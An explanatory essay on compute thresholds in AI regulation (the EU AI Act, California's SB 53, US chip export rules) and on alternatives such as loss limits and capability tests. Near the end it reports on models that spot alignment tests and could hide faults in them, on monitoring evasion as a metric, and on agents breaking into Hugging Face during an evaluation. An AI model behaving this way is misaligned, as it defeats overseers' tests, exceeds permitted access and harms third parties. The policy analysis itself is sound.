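Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled people because large amounts of it are easy to detect, its owners can keep others from using it, officials can measure it, and a few companies make nearly all the chips. A new enabler could weaken these properties, depending on what it is.

Regulators can detect the largest training runs because they need so much equipment. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. But if Byrnes is right that a brain-like method could match human abilities with very little compute, ten H100s might be enough, drawing about 13 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens. A regulator watching for large clusters in 2012 would have found Google's experiment with 1,000 machines and missed AlexNet, which trained on two gaming cards.

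Excluding others from compute works because a chip is a physical object that its owner can refuse to share, whereas anyone can copy a published method or dataset. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Of the four main enablers of deep learning, only graphics chips could have been kept from anyone for long, and only by acting early. By 2008 Nvidia counted 100 million CUDA-capable GPUs, which nobody could have recalled.

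Officials could still count chips and operations after a new enabler arrived, but the count would be a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The meaning of a FLOP has already changed somewhat, because developers now train with numbers shorter than the 32-bit ones used for AlexNet. This is partly why Sastry and colleagues prefer to count "operations" of any kind.

Supply might stay concentrated in a few companies for longer. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML makes. A new kind of AI chip would probably need the same factories. Sastry and colleagues considered quantum, optical and brain-inspired hardware and expected none of them to remove the need for ordinary chips soon. An enabler that runs well on older chips is a bigger threat to this concentration, because many more factories can make those chips.

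More efficient methods only partly weaken these rules, because they help everyone, including the companies with the most chips. As long as extra compute still improves a model, the most capable models will come from a few developers with huge clusters, even as last year's abilities take less compute to reproduce. The transformer fits this pattern because its advantage grows with scale. The argument is less reassuring for abilities that are dangerous even in models far behind the frontier. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a specialized model trained with that little compute could be harmful.

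### The European and Californian thresholds

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, both use training compute to determine which developers have extra duties.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
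| Models below the threshold | The Commission can add them individually | Not covered |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology from 2027 |

In Europe, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results or number of users, so it can respond to an advance that needs little compute. California defines a frontier model by compute alone.

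The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because someone might use one to design a weapon. Officials had already identified that danger, so they could write an exception for it, but they can't do the same for an enabler they haven't thought of.

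Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million in rented chips and 10²⁵ about $7 million. A threshold therefore spares universities and small companies without anyone having to define "small". (The estimate is on the low side. At the price they assumed, $1.80 an hour for an H100, it requires the chips to run at about 72% of their peak rate. At 40% the larger run would cost about $126 million.)

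### How quickly a fixed number ages

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, about the rate researchers have measured for language models, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁶/3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in three years. A model with that ability would then fall below both the Californian and European thresholds.

The result depends heavily on the rate. The table compares the threefold rate with the slower rate Cotra assumed in 2020 and the much faster rate that METR's findings about Anthropic in 2026 would imply under some rough assumptions.

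| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 32-fold | 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 months |

At the threefold rate, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP offsets about two years of progress. At the fastest rate, it offsets less than a year of progress, and California's reviews are a year apart. Sastry and colleagues recommended reviewing thresholds at least once a year, which seemed frequent in 2024.

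Chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows 2.7-fold in three years. This improvement and the 27-fold gain in efficiency would together reduce the cost of a $70 million training run to about $1 million. Small developers might not get the full saving, because some algorithmic gains appear only in large models.

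A fixed threshold also covers more models as budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Many of those models would be well behind the best of their time. So regulators have reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it, and Heim and Koessler admit that the right direction isn't obvious.

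In December 2026 Anthropic gave the strongest evidence so far for lowering the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov commented there that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

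McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers because it believes its training is more efficient. That makes the recommendation more credible, though outsiders can't check the comparison while other developers keep their figures secret.

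### Is a threshold only a first filter?

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (both quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but none of these links is exact. They reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a threshold, which should be to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The precautions a developer must take should then depend on tests of those models. Similarly, EU law requires a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it creates, but the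 number of users doesn't determine what the platform must do about those risks.

They also point out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Tests of a finished model have neither advantage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports the same division of labor and says that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

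A developer whose model turns out to be safe has lost only some time and money on tests, which is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about rules that only require developers to register. Such rules cost little, and the government learns from them who is building large models.

Calling the threshold a filter is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds leave out dangerous models, because a filter sends only the models above it for closer inspection. If a new enabler made a dangerous model possible at 10²⁴ FLOP, that model would not get the careful tests that Heim and Koessler recommend unless some other rule required them. The Commission's power to add models individually helps only after someone has told it about the model.

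In May 2024, Heim and Koessler accepted that a new approach could break the link between compute and risk, but they expected any such change to be gradual. OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months later, and reinforcement learning soon produced large gains without larger pretraining runs. Heim and Koessler had also recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually added only about 1% more compute. The EU and California wisely count later training as well, although a FLOP count still understates improvements that come from using compute better.

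Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI, just as pretraining seemed to be "hitting a wall". If there was a slowdown, it ended by 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining losses began falling quickly again. But laws also have to work in years when progress comes from something other than larger pretraining runs.

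Developers can also apply more compute when people use a model, for example by letting it reason for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might let a model below a training threshold match one above it. The gain has limits, because a model eventually stops making good use of extra time. Counting this compute toward the threshold would be difficult, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which a developer can't know in advance.

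### Chips for games and chips for data centers

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, a data center chip, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992.

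The RTX 4090 went on sale five days after the department announced the rule. It does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of nearly 5,300, higher than the A100's. But a gaming computer rarely needs more than one graphics card, so the RTX 4090 has no fast links to other chips, and the rule did not cover it.

A year later the department dropped the condition about links. It added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, and began to distinguish between chips by purpose. The table gives a simplified version of the October 2023 rule for sales to China.

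| Score | Designed or marketed for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | License required | License required, unless the seller notifies the department and it does not object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | License or notice required if performance density is high enough | No restriction |
| Below 1,600 | No restriction | No restriction |

Nvidia told investors that the new rule covered the RTX 4090. Gaming chips with scores below 4,800 remained unrestricted, but a data center chip with the same score and area might need a license.

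The exemption for consumer hardware has a sensible aim. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to leave such hardware alone because controls on it would intrude on many people who pose no risk. They estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Gaming cards also lack the memory and fast connections needed for the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips.

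But the history of deep learning gives a reason not to rely on a chip's intended purpose. Nvidia designed the GTX 580 for games and advertised it to gamers, so a purpose test in 2010 would have exempted the card later used to train AlexNet. It would have covered the Tesla cards that Nvidia sold for scientific computing. In 2004, researchers in Seoul and at Microsoft were already running neural networks on graphics cards, but Nvidia had no data center card for such a test to cover.

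A limit on performance would have worked better. On the Commerce Department's scale, the Tesla C2050 of 2010 would score about 33 and the GTX 580, a gaming card, about 51, so a limit set just below the best data center card would have covered both. But it would also have restricted the gaming cards that a great many people could buy, because of a use that very few had noticed. No government would have done that in 2010, and it is hard to say that one should have.

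A purpose test relies on what a company expected its customers to do, but in exaptation the customers find the new use first. The company's designs and advertising follow, in Nvidia's case about a decade later. The test becomes accurate once the company has adapted its products to the new use, so it works fairly well for AI chips now but would probably work badly for whatever comes next. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that consumer chips and the AI chips that concern regulators may become harder to separate.

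They also discuss a rule based on what a chip can do. A manufacturer could build AI chips that exchange data quickly only within a group of approved size, which would prevent customers from joining them into a very large cluster. This wouldn't affect gamers, because games don't benefit from thousands of linked cards. The idea is still speculative, and it assumes that dangerous training needs a large cluster.

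The quantity that matters most in a chip can also change. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider some sales to China case by case, for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2022 rule had no limit on memory bandwidth, but high-bandwidth memory has become so important to AI that a measure of arithmetic alone no longer describes a chip well enough.

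### Limits based on loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss, which reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's expectation that transformative new capabilities will appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. Pachocki admits not knowing what the capabilities will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Loss appeals to people worried about surprises mainly because it can show that something has changed before anyone knows what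 to test for.

A loss threshold would have caught some past enablers that a compute threshold would have missed. Transformers, for example, reached a lower loss than LSTMs with the same compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, called loss much better than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

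Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of a speed limit on AI but described three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists the drawbacks, with figures from Anthropic's internal capability index.

The most serious problem with limiting pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

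Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its reported loss worse without weakening the model. Compute is harder to understate because a cloud provider can check how much a customer used.

The remaining drawback is that if only pretraining is limited, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give a model aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica mentions that Anthropic also worries that companies could use a pause at the limit to find better ways to train.

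Losses are also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a probability of one quarter. If one model treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39 per token, while if the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 per token.

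Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem, but the companies would also have to measure loss on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data. Without these corrections, a common limit would restrict Anthropic before OpenAI, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to a simple limit on loss. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, however, don't depend on how Anthropic divides its text.

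Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Which measures would register a new enabler

The table applies compute, loss and capability tests to several changes, most of which have already happened.

| Change | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability tests |
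|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips, used for larger training runs | Rises | Falls | Scores rise |
| Better training text | No change | Falls, if the text used for measurement is similar | Scores rise |
| A more efficient design, such as the transformer | No change | Falls | Scores rise |
| Reinforcement learning | Rises, but by less than the gain might suggest | No change | Scores rise |
| Longer reasoning when people use the model | No change | No change | Scores rise, if the test allows enough time |
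| A brain-like method that needs little compute | Stays low | May not apply | Scores rise, if anyone tests it |
| When the result is known | Before training | During or after pretraining | After training |

Capability tests register the most, because they measure what a model does, however it came to do it. One serious weakness is that they cover only the abilities someone thought to test, so they could miss unexpected ones that an enabler brings. Another is that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In November 2026 Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. Such a model could hide its faults in alignment tests and still do its best in capability tests.

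A government can also use an estimate of compute to require security measures before training begins. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, someone may already have used it inside the company or stolen it.

The ImageNet contest, a test of capability, revealed deep learning's breakthrough as soon as AlexNet entered. AlexNet was trained with about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one two-hundred-millionth of California's threshold, and it classified pictures, so it had no loss on text to report. The contest worked because anyone could enter, whatever their budget, and the Toronto group wanted to win. Open contests could still bring a small laboratory's method to a regulator's attention, but a developer who wanted to keep a valuable method secret would have no reason to enter.
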